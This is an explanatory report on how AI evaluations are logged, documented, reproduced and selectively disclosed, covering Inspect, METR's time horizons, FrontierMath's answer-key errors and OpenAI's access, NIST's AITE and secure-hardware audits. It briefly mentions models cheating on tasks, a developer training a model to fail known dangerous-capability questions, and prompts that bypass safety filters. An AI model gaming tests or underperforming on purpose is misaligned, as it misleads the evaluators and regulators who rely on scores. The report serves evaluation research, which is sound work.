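Logs are useful in disputes about which runs should count. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* page lists one command that excludes chosen samples from the results and another that scores them as empty attempts. Two of the ways METR treated GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating were close to these, and they gave very different time horizons. An outsider with logs of those runs could try both and check which attempts METR had classed as cheating.

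| Question | Can a log answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the testers calculate the score correctly? | Yes |
| Would another grader give a different score? | Yes, though an AI grader costs tokens |
| Did the model cheat, refuse or run out of tokens? | Usually |
| How much does the score vary between runs? | Only if the testers ran each sample several times |
| Would a lower message limit have changed the score? | Roughly, by checking which runs had succeeded by then |
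| Would another prompt, a new harness or a larger budget have changed it? | No |

Outsiders can also study questions the original testers never asked. Researchers at Princeton University had a language model check transcripts from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench against a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested. An accuracy score would not have shown this, because a wrong refund lowers it by the same amount as any other failure.

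By default, Inspect's logs include the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that cause errors. This is enough to check that the set-up worked at the start, but not to investigate a problem that began halfway through. Testers can save every call, but this makes the logs larger, and they can already take up several gigabytes.

If a run stops early, Inspect can reuse the finished samples, which it matches to the dataset by ID. It may match them wrongly without a warning if the samples have no IDs of their own and the user shuffles them outside Inspect.

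Rescoring a stranger's log also carries a security risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect score* page warns that the command runs code named in the log, so people should use it only on logs they trust. Specifying a different scorer avoids loading the original task file, but the command still uses the models named in the log. An outsider who doubts a company's result may have to examine the log before rescoring it, or write a separate program to read it.

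A log's reliability also depends on its owner's honesty. Inspect's editing functions record corrections, but a dishonest tester could presumably alter the file by other means. Depositing a hash of the log with a third party right after the run would make later changes easy to detect, but it would not reveal that a tester had run the evaluation five times and deposited a hash of only the best log.

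### METR's move to Inspect

METR built its own testing software, Vivaria, in 2023. It is now winding down Vivaria's development and recommends Inspect for new projects. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, its first set of time horizons based on Inspect.

At the same time, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Many of the changes dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that models could easily pass by cheating.

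METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old version of the test. It left out others because they were no longer public, needed major changes to the harness, or had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. It kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its long-run trend combines results from both versions.

Most estimates stayed within their earlier confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just below its old interval. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

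A reader who saw only the old and new figures couldn't tell whether the tasks or the software had caused these shifts. METR therefore ran some models with both tools on the same tasks:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
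| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | not reported | not reported |

For o3, switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 minutes in Inspect. The change of tasks therefore seems to have had a larger effect than the change of software, which agrees with METR's view that the software caused a relatively small share of the changes.

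The software still had some effect, as GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks. METR thinks both models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts, and that Vivaria's happened to suit them slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was 34% higher in Inspect, but METR found no significant difference in its task scores, so chance could explain the gap.

Other evaluators could copy this approach when they change tools, but only while the old models are still available. METR ran two models on the new tasks in Vivaria before the developers withdrew those models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page also links to the raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can recalculate the time horizons.

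### What reporting standards ask for

**NIST AI 800-2.** NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton researchers' comments on the draft, its practices include documenting settings, considering whether to publish results for each question as well as the totals, and stating the limits of claims. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want it to go further and call transcripts a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents.

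*Best Practice* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft but is written for outside evaluators. It advises them to keep complete logs of the model's work and any AI grader's decisions, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompts, and the settings for generation and scoring. It also recommends labeling each log by purpose, such as debugging, tuning or the final test. Without these labels, a tester could run an evaluation several times and present the best attempt as the planned one.

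*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for how developers describe chemical and biological evaluations in their model reports. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge a published report. It is meant to give third parties enough information to assess an evaluation's quality, though rerunning it would require more.

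Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, offers a common file format, or schema, for evaluation results from any source. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, whether they were the model's developer or an outsider, how they accessed the model, what settings they used, and whether a high score is good or bad. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. Converters translate logs from Inspect, lm-eval and Stanford University's HELM into this format. If two teams report different scores for the same model and benchmark, the database keeps both, along with the details that might explain the difference.

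The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for evaluators inside AI companies protect an evaluator's freedom to publish, but leave the detailed contents of a report to the other standards.

| Standard | Scope | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 from NIST | Automated benchmark tests of models and agents | Documented settings, question-level results, qualified claims and, as an emerging practice, transcripts | Voluntary; draft of January 2026, comments closed on 31 March |
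| *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Automated tests, mainly of capabilities, by outside evaluators using existing benchmarks | Full logs, model and code versions, provider, settings, safeguards, uncertainty | Guidance, completed in July 2026 |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Chemical and biological benchmark tests in model reports | 28 criteria in six categories | Version 1, 2025 |
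| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Evaluators inside AI companies | Freedom to publish methods, findings and evidence, with limited redactions | Open letter, 2026 |
| Schema by Batzner and colleagues | Results of any AI evaluation | Source, model, settings and scoring; most details optional | In use, with over 200,000 results by May 2026 |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates the network's guidance to 24 July. The guidance still links to the January NIST draft rather than a final version.

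Most of the network's advice concerns what evaluators should record, so a team could follow it carefully and still publish only a score. The team's records would help an auditor with access to them, but not an outsider who has only the report.

### How much evaluators disclose

Researchers have done little to measure whether these standards change what evaluators publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three developers' spring 2025 reports against STREAM. All three came out before STREAM, so they can serve as a baseline but can't show whether developers follow it. Measuring the standard's effect would require scoring later reports the same way, and preferably comparing them with reports on hacking, which STREAM does not cover.

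In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, only three of eight developers' reports described elicitation methods. Even CAISI, which had published its own draft guidance about five months earlier, omitted the number of attempts, the rule for matching flags and several settings from its report on GLM-5.2. It may well have recorded all of these internally, but publishing them would have taken a few lines, and none looks dangerous to release.

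Batzner and colleagues counted 31 formats in evaluation results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They report that researchers can spend weeks preparing data before analysing many evaluations together. Their schema should reduce this work, but converting results to it can't recover missing details, such as a temperature setting that nobody recorded.

### One tool, one bug

If UK AISI, CAISI and METR all use Inspect, a bug in it could affect all three, and their matching results would look like independent confirmation.

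Suppose two teams write their own harnesses, and each harness independently has a 5% chance of containing a serious scoring bug. Both teams will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, and even then their scores will probably disagree. If they instead share a better-tested harness with a 2% chance of such a bug, each team is less likely to be wrong, but both will be wrong in 2% of cases, eight times as often, and comparing their scores will not reveal the bug.

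Bugs in shared tools are a realistic concern. The UK AI Security Institute publishes a list of corrections to Inspect, some of which affect scores and logs. In one case, Inspect dropped the combined results of repeated attempts when users processed certain logs in a particular way. In another, a cleared score field could appear unchanged.

The list also partly answers the objection. Many people look for mistakes in a widely used open tool, and anyone who used an affected version can find out, while a bug in a company's private harness may stay hidden for years. Saved logs also help, because a team can correct a scoring bug by regrading the old answers. A bug that changed the model's input costs more to fix, because the team has to rerun the model.

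Evaluators can keep most of the benefits of a shared tool and still have an independent check. One team could run the model in Inspect, and another could score the saved answers with its own code. For the most important results, the second team should also run a sample of the tasks in a different harness. Without a second tool to compare with, METR would not have noticed that GPT-4o and o3 did better in Vivaria, and it will lose that check if it stops maintaining Vivaria.

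### Tests that are easy to score

Standard tools work best when a program or another model can score the answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can push evaluators to test skills that machines can score easily instead of the skills they care about. For example, a test of biological knowledge is much easier to automate than a test of whether a beginner can do the laboratory work.

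The scope of the network's document reflects this bias. It leaves out red teaming, human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and tests of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to agent tests. These evaluations are often the ones that matter most for safety, so the best-documented evidence about a model may not be the most important.

Biderman and colleagues report that people trained models to match the format of a public leaderboard, including the separators used in particular versions of lm-eval. This raises scores without improving the underlying skill. The choice of format can also hurt developers who don't do this. On the easier ARC questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the lettered one. If the lettered format had been standard from the start, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless.

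These are good reasons to use several formats but weak objections to shared software, because Inspect allows custom scorers, and lm-eval can run many prompts for the same benchmark and show how the scores vary. The network advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a sample, and to decide deliberately whether to automate a test. NIST says CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

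### Complete reports that nobody can repeat

A team can satisfy a checklist without making its work repeatable. For example, it may answer "yes" when asked whether it reported its settings, even if it wrote only "developer's recommended values". Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing full prompts but note that prompts alone don't guarantee perfect reproducibility. Even with a complete description, others can't repeat an evaluation if the model is private or no longer available. The Code of Practice accepts a standard tool as possible evidence, but using one doesn't guarantee reproducibility either, because a company can run Inspect on a secret dataset.

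Every Eval Ever has especially loose requirements for a valid record. Its software checks that the compulsory fields are present and have the right type, but few fields are compulsory. Batzner and colleagues chose this because stricter rules would have excluded many existing results. They also show when a setting is missing instead of filling in a default. This is sensible for a database that collects old results, but a regulator deciding whether to rely on a new evaluation should ask for much more.

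Checklists are still worth having because they make omissions easier to notice. Without one, a reader may not realize that a report omits the number of attempts. Checklists also help honest teams, which often leave out settings because they seem obvious.

Some of the weakness comes from asking people to describe their own work. Inspect can export a run's configuration directly from the log, so evaluators are less likely to forget details or round numbers. They could publish the exported file with the report, after removing anything dangerous.

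The most direct way to test a report is to ask someone outside the team to rerun a few tasks using only the report. Every question that person has to ask points to a missing detail. For a benchmark with public tasks and an available model, this might take a day or two, and the team could fix any gaps before publication.

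## Openness and security in releasing evaluation materials

Outsiders can rerun an evaluation only if the original team shares its tasks, and many teams have good reasons not to. Published questions can end up in training data, and a full record of a successful attack could help a criminal. But a team can often publish its code and settings safely even if the questions have to stay secret.

Only 12 of the 338 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark are public, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page gives the full prompt, the limit of 1 million tokens per problem, the software library versions and a link to the code. Readers can also look through logs of models working on the public problems.

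| Component | What outsiders can check with it | Main harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Whether they are clear and test the right skill | Contamination |
| Answers and explanations | Whether the answer key is right | Contamination, and help to attackers in some fields |
| Harness and grader code | Whether the software does what the report describes | Usually little, unless it contains attack tools |
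| Transcripts | Cheating, refusals and grading mistakes | All the harms in this table, because transcripts can contain everything else |
| Elicitation methods | Whether the test drew out the model's full ability | Ways around safeguards, and loss of trade secrets |
| Settings and scores for each numbered question | Whether two results agree | Very little |

Transcripts are the hardest component to release because complete transcripts include the evaluation questions, often with correct answers. A team that wants to keep its questions secret therefore can't publish complete transcripts.

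### Four kinds of harm

**Contamination** happens when test tasks or answers reach a model through its training data or a search during the test. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's questions by itself and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score about 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%, and a second team that repeats the test will also get about 60%.

If a model has memorized the published answers to a hacking test, it looks more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards. It is more worrying if a developer trains a model on the published requests from a refusal test, because the model may refuse those requests and still comply with similar ones, so it looks safer than it is.

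Keeping questions secret reduces contamination but doesn't rule it out, because a company that hosts a model receives the questions when someone tests it through an API. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. Those servers returned so many errors that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

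A secret question can also have a public answer that its author doesn't know about. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* allow models to look up papers, so this wasn't cheating, but the problem was easier than its author had thought.

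The risk that released materials will help attackers varies by field. In biology and chemistry, the answers and explanations are usually more dangerous than the questions, and they stay dangerous because the science doesn't change. In cybersecurity tests, a working exploit becomes less useful once most users have installed the fix. In both cases, the harm depends on how much the material adds to what an attacker could already find.

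The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers two biology tests that probably call for different release policies. Both cover laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so publishing it might do more harm by contaminating training data than by helping attackers. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because of their potential use in weapons, and its answers could be more useful to an attacker.

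Elicitation methods can be dangerous even if the questions are harmless. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters may learn how to bypass them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

Training or tuning to the test is deliberate, unlike most contamination. A developer may need only the topics and format, not the exact questions. In tests of dangerous skills, the developer may want a low score. It could train a model to fail the known questions without removing the underlying skill, and anyone who reran the test would get the same reassuring result.

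Loss of trade secrets mainly hurts the developer. Charnock and colleagues explain that log probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass on knowledge. A developer that withholds something for "security" may be protecting trade secrets or trying to avoid helping attackers, so it should state which in its report.

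### The argument for secrecy

The case for keeping an evaluation secret rests on three premises:

1. Publication spoils the test or helps people misuse AI.
2. This loss outweighs what outside scrutiny would find.
3. Trusted parties can do the checking instead.

The first premise is true of most answer keys and of transcripts from hazardous tests, but not of many details that reports leave out, such as the number of attempts or the token limit. It can't justify withholding a whole evaluation when only part is sensitive.

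Some tests have no answers to leak because they use unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a set of 68 such problems, written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A program checks any proof a model produces, so the testers don't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page describes another set of unsolved problems, chosen partly because a program can verify their solutions. Contamination becomes a problem for these tests only after someone publishes a solution.

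The testers can still misstate the problems. Epoch had AI translate 18 of the 68 problems into Lean and warns that there may be errors. Unsolved problems are also too hard for many purposes. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in Epoch's other set, and a benchmark can't rank models that all score zero. Biology tests can rarely use this approach, because a program can't verify most advice about laboratory work.

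#### What secrecy cost FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a good test of the second premise because expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, and nearly all of the problems stayed private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, after human checks, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, having found errors in 147 (42%).

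Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors small but critical. All models scored higher on the corrected version, though their ranking stayed similar. The errors in FrontierMath therefore did not badly distort comparisons between models, but they led people to underestimate how good AI was at mathematics. If all 147 errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers, a perfect model would have scored only 58%. The highest possible score was probably above that, since some errors may have done less damage.

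Outside readers might have found the errors sooner. If 42% of problems are flawed, a random sample of 12 will contain about five flawed ones on average, and the chance of it containing none is 0.58¹², or about 0.1%. Epoch may have chosen its public problems more carefully than at random, but even a few mistakes in them would have been a reason to check the rest.

However, publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the materials for errors. One of FrontierMath's public problems had an error in its statement, which Epoch fixed in January 2026, almost 11 months after the date in the problem set's name. Several models had given the right answer to the problem as written, but the grader had marked those answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified was fully public, but OpenAI took until 2026 to report how many of the tasks were flawed. Epoch also found the 147 errors without publishing the problems.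 AI tools now make private reviews cheaper, which weakens the case for publication.

The second premise is therefore plausible for a mathematics benchmark that people mainly use to rank models. It is much less convincing for tests of dangerous skills, because wrong answer keys usually lower scores, and developers rely on low scores when they release a model. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions in a weapons-related test, but 42% of the answer keys are wrong. Its score will be about 0.8 × 58% = 46%. If the developer adds safeguards only if the score reaches 50%, the errors alone could lead to an unsafe release.

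#### Who did the checking

The third premise depends on who the trusted parties are and what they have agreed to. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch can test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. An independent team that wanted to check the answer key would therefore need permission from a company whose own models the benchmark evaluates.

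The public learned about this arrangement late because Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement, and that permission came only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement either, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access in advance.

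The safeguards against misuse of this access were weak at first. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, and cited a separate set that OpenAI could not see. But *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this set did not exist yet. Epoch's clarification says that it was still finalizing the set, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

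Later results let outsiders look for signs of an unfair advantage. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the main set and 28 of the 48 in the hardest tier.

| Problems | GPT-5.4 Pro, solutions available to OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Main set (Tiers 1–3) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Hardest tier (Tier 4) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

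The gaps point in opposite directions, and Epoch found that neither is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight problems in the hardest tier over two runs, five of which were held out. These results show no sign that OpenAI trained on the solutions.

But the held-out sets are too small to rule it out. In the main set, the standard error of the 10-point gap is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 7.5 points

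so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 points. OpenAI also has the questions for all 290 problems and could in principle have worked out the missing solutions itself.

OpenAI may well have kept its promise, and Epoch deserves some credit for being willing to publish these comparisons. But outsiders had to trust that promise, and for a while they didn't know they were relying on it. The third premise is reasonable if the checkers disclose who pays them and who has seen the material, and if the company under test can't decide who else may check it.

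### Releasing part of the material

Evaluators don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The main options in between leave outsiders with different things to take on trust:

| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Whether a model has memorized the marker | That developers filter out marked files and nobody copied the questions without the marker |
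| Public sample, held-out remainder | The quality of the sample | That the remaining questions are similar and equally well checked |
| Delayed release | Everything in the release, but only later | The result until then |
| Published hash | That the test has not changed since | That the questions and answers are good |
| Redacted report | The reasoning that remains | That the missing passages support the conclusion |
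| Vetted access | Who checked the material and what they concluded | The reviewers' competence and independence |
| Secure hardware | Which model, code and questions produced the score | The hardware maker, and the quality of the questions |

A canary string is a long random code that a test's creators put in every file. Model developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the first half of the code and ask for the rest. The model is very unlikely to guess it, so a correct answer means that the code was in its training data, though perhaps on a page that only discussed the test. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the test was absent, because the model may have learned the questions without memorizing the code. Canary strings take little effort to add, but they work only if developers cooperate, and they don't stop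 attackers from reading the files.

A public sample shows readers what the questions look like and lets a second team check that its software works. Evaluators should choose the sample at random, because publishing their clearest questions would give readers too favourable an impression of the rest. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the held-out ones may have learned the public ones in training, though small samples, such as FrontierMath's, make this hard to detect.

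With delayed release, evaluators set a date or condition in advance, such as the best models scoring above 90%. They then publish the questions, answers and transcripts, and retire the test because later scores could be contaminated. They lose little by retiring it, since a test that most models pass has already lost much of its value. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 already scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. But people discover errors only after they have relied on the results. Delay also suits hacking tests better than biology tests, because software companies can fix the flaws before the release.

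Published hashes commit evaluators to a particular version of a test, which matters because tests change. Epoch's January 2026 corrections to FrontierMath, for example, produced version 1.1.4. To keep short answers secret, evaluators have to add a random number to each answer before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could hash the letters A to D and see which one matches.

If each question has its own hash, outsiders can also check a private test by sampling:

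1. The evaluators publish a numbered list of hashes before they run the test.
2. An outsider picks 20 numbers at random.
3. The evaluators show those 20 questions and answers, with their random numbers, to a vetted reviewer.
4. The reviewer recalculates the hashes, which proves that the evaluators have not substituted better questions, and then reports how many contain mistakes.

The public then has a fair estimate of the error rate without seeing any questions.

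Redacted reports keep the argument public while leaving out the dangerous details. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. A redaction is easier to trust if the report states what kind of information is missing, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it. A note such as "We removed two prompts that bypassed the filters" is much more informative than an unexplained black bar.

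Vetted access gives selected people the material itself. Hurel and colleagues treat access to evaluation data as a separate category with its own security risks, so a reviewer could see the test without special access to the model. The safeguards for model access, such as expiring accounts and staff screening, also suit this material. Charnock and colleagues also suggest document rooms on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues add that only some members of an audit team might see the most sensitive material, or that an AI model could summarize it. A summary would be a poor substitute when reviewers are looking for small errors like those in FrontierMath.

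### NIST as a neutral host

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers can't see. It works like this:

1. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task.
2. A model provider volunteers a model for testing.
3. NIST runs the model on the data, using the same metrics for every model.
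4. NIST publishes the model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty.

AITE protects data providers from leaks and gives developers a comparison that their competitors can't prepare for. NIST doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to favour one of them. Unlike Epoch with FrontierMath, it also doesn't need to give any developer access to the questions.

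But the public can't check the datasets. If 42% of the answers in one of them were wrong, only NIST and the data provider could notice. NIST could reduce this risk by asking vetted specialists to review a random sample of each dataset and publishing the error rate they find.

The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period and says the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *FAQs* caution that these results may not apply to other data and tasks.

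AITE might eventually suit hazardous tests, although none of its first tasks seems hazardous. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government information that isn't secret. But its road map lists sufficient security for such data as an aim for the finished programme, so anyone with a dangerous dataset should ask which protections are already in place before sharing it. Some weapons-related material may need stronger protection than this category provides.

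### Testing without seeing each other's material

With a neutral host, both sides still have to hand over their material. Secure hardware could remove that need. A trusted execution environment certifies which software it ran and also encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype in which an auditor tests a model without seeing its weights and the developer doesn't see the questions:

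1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and code.
2. The secure environment starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that links the key to that software.
3. The auditor and the developer check the statement. The auditor then encrypts the test, the developer encrypts the model, and both upload their files. Only the secure environment can decrypt them.
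4. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall score. It also signs a record that links the score to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
5. The record goes into a public log. If the developer later serves the model from a secure environment as well, users can check that they are getting the model that earned the score.

An outsider who trusts the hardware can therefore verify that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of questions. Such verification would have settled part of the dispute over o3's FrontierMath score.

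The prototype ran on ordinary processors, so it was slow and could hold only a small model. Schnabl and colleagues used a version of Llama-3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits.

| | Secure environment, 4-bit model | Graphics chip, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Score on MMLU (500 questions) | 51.4% | 58.9% |

At 2,000 tokens a question, a 300-question test would use 600,000 tokens. In the secure environment it would cost about $35 and take almost four days, compared with less than a dollar and 50 minutes on the graphics chip. An evaluator could accept that for a short test, but not for long agent tests, since generating 100 million tokens in the secure environment would take more than a year and a half.

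Schnabl and colleagues think secure graphics chips could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. But these chips can't yet securely split a model between them, so the largest models won't fit. Testing a compressed version instead is a poor way to check for dangerous skills, because a lower score could make the full model look safer than it is. Compression was one of the reasons for a lower score in the prototype.

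Users also have to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of secure environment. Running the test on hardware from different makers would make a false score easier to detect, but it would also make a leak more likely, because an attacker would need to break only one maker's hardware.

The environment releases only one number, which is its most serious weakness for reproducibility. This protects the questions and the model, but it also hides wrong answer keys, refusals and cheating. FrontierMath's old scores would all have passed such an audit and received valid signatures. The two sides could agree to release more, such as how many questions the model refused and on how many it ran out of tokens. They would still need people to check the questions before the test.

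CAISI is researching similar methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for analysing data without copying it from its owner. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced their research agreement in March. The agreement covers evaluations where the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, for example because of trade secrets, privacy or national security. CAISI expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

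The announcement contains research aims but no results. Schnabl and colleagues consider an earlier OpenMined evaluation in secure hardware too specialized and hard to reproduce, so it is worth checking whether the new work does better. Charnock and colleagues add that some of these systems need all parties online at the same time, and that the technology probably has to become more efficient before companies can rely on it at scale.

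### Example: a 300-question virology test

Suppose a non-profit tests a new closed model on 300 virology questions it has written, and the developer cites the low score as evidence that the model doesn't need extra safeguards. The non-profit wants outsiders to be able to check the result without contaminating the test or helping anyone misuse a virus.

The non-profit first asks biosecurity experts to sort the questions. They decide that 240 deal with ordinary laboratory methods and that 60 are too sensitive to show to anyone who hasn't been vetted. The non-profit publishes a random 30 of the 240 and holds out the other 210. It publishes a hash of every question before the test.

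| Component | The public receives | Vetted reviewers receive | Errors that could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 public questions | Questions, answers and explanations | The same | Few, if virologists take the time to read them |
| 210 held-out questions | Topics and hashes | Questions, answers and explanations | Mistakes that all the reviewers share |
| 60 sensitive questions | Their number and hashes | Two or three named virologists read them in a secure room | Wrong answers on subjects that few reviewers know well |
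| Harness and grader | All the code | The same | Grading mistakes that only the private answers trigger |
| Transcripts | Those for the 30 public questions | The rest, with those for the sensitive questions only in the secure room | Refusals or lost answers that reviewers overlook |
| Elicitation | Settings, token limit, attempts and a general description | Full prompts, and controlled access to the model without safeguards | Weak prompting, which the public can't judge |
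| Scores | A result for each numbered question | The same | Discarded runs, unless the non-profit also logs every run |

A regulator could receive the whole package under the regulator's own confidentiality rules. The model's developer gets only what the public gets, although its servers will process all 300 questions during the test. Secure hardware can't hold a model this large yet, so the non-profit has to rely on a contract that bars the developer from storing or reading the questions.

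The public sample offers limited reassurance. Even if virologists find no mistakes in the 30 questions, about 20 of the 240 could be flawed at the 95% confidence limit. Twenty wrong answer keys would lower a perfect model's score on the whole test by almost 7 points. The sample also provides no information about the 60 sensitive questions, which are the most relevant to the developer's claim and have the fewest reviewers.

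Nor would the sample detect mild contamination. If a later model gets about half the questions right, the gap between its scores on the 30 public and 210 held-out questions has a standard error of

√(0.25 / 30 + 0.25 / 210) ≈ 9.8 points

Only a gap of about 19 points or more would be statistically significant. Publishing 60 questions would lower that threshold to about 15 points but leave 30 fewer for future tests.

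The non-profit should also publish which questions it skipped. The developer of Beam, for instance, used only the 107 text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and excluded the 172 that require images. The developer states this clearly in its report and warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points on the 107 questions and 3.0 on all 279. When a test is private, readers can't tell whether two teams used the same subset unless the teams list the skipped questions by number.

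To check the 60 sensitive questions, the non-profit could ask a second group of vetted virologists to answer them without seeing the key. If the second group disagrees with the key on 12 questions, the two groups can discuss those 12 in the secure room and correct any mistakes. The non-profit can then publish the number of corrections and the new score without revealing the questions. This check would still miss any question that both groups got wrong in the same way.

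## Sharing evaluation materials with regulators

A regulator can receive materials that a company would never publish, such as working exploits or prompts that get past safety filters. In the EU, companies can send them to the AI Office. The European Commission's Code of Practice accepts a secure release to the Office as evidence that an evaluation is reproducible, if the release contains "adequate amounts" of:

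- evaluation data
- evaluation code
- documentation of the methodology and methods
- the evaluation environment and the computing environment
- elicitation techniques

The list doesn't include the model, so even if a company released everything on the list, the AI Office couldn't run the original test unless it could get the same version of the model some other way.

### What "adequate amounts" could mean

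The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate", so companies and the AI Office have to work out how much material is adequate. On a lenient reading, the Office needs only enough to understand the test and judge the method, and a written description with a few sample tasks might be sufficient. A stricter reading would require enough to recalculate the score, which means all the transcripts and the scoring code. The strictest would require everything needed to rerun the test except the model.

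The strictest reading fits the Code's definition of reproducibility best. But the Code also says that the detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk. A company could reasonably supply a full package for the hacking test it used to decide whether to release a model, and much less for a test that did not affect that decision.

A good test of a release's adequacy is whether an engineer at the AI Office can get the evaluation running without asking the company for help. The release's size is a poor guide, because a multiple-choice test may fit into one small file, while copies of every machine in a simulated company network take up far more space. A nearly complete package can also be useless if the missing file contains the agent's instructions.

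### An example package for a hacking test

Suppose a developer tests a closed model on 200 hacking challenges, with three attempts at each and a limit of 5 million tokens per attempt. It uses a version of the model trained not to refuse. The model succeeds in 132 of the 600 attempts, or 22%. The developer had decided to add safeguards if the success rate reached 30%, so it releases the model without them.

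| Item on the Code's list | What the package contains |
|---|---|
| Evaluation data | The 200 challenges with their files, flags and working solutions; all 600 transcripts; a result for each run |
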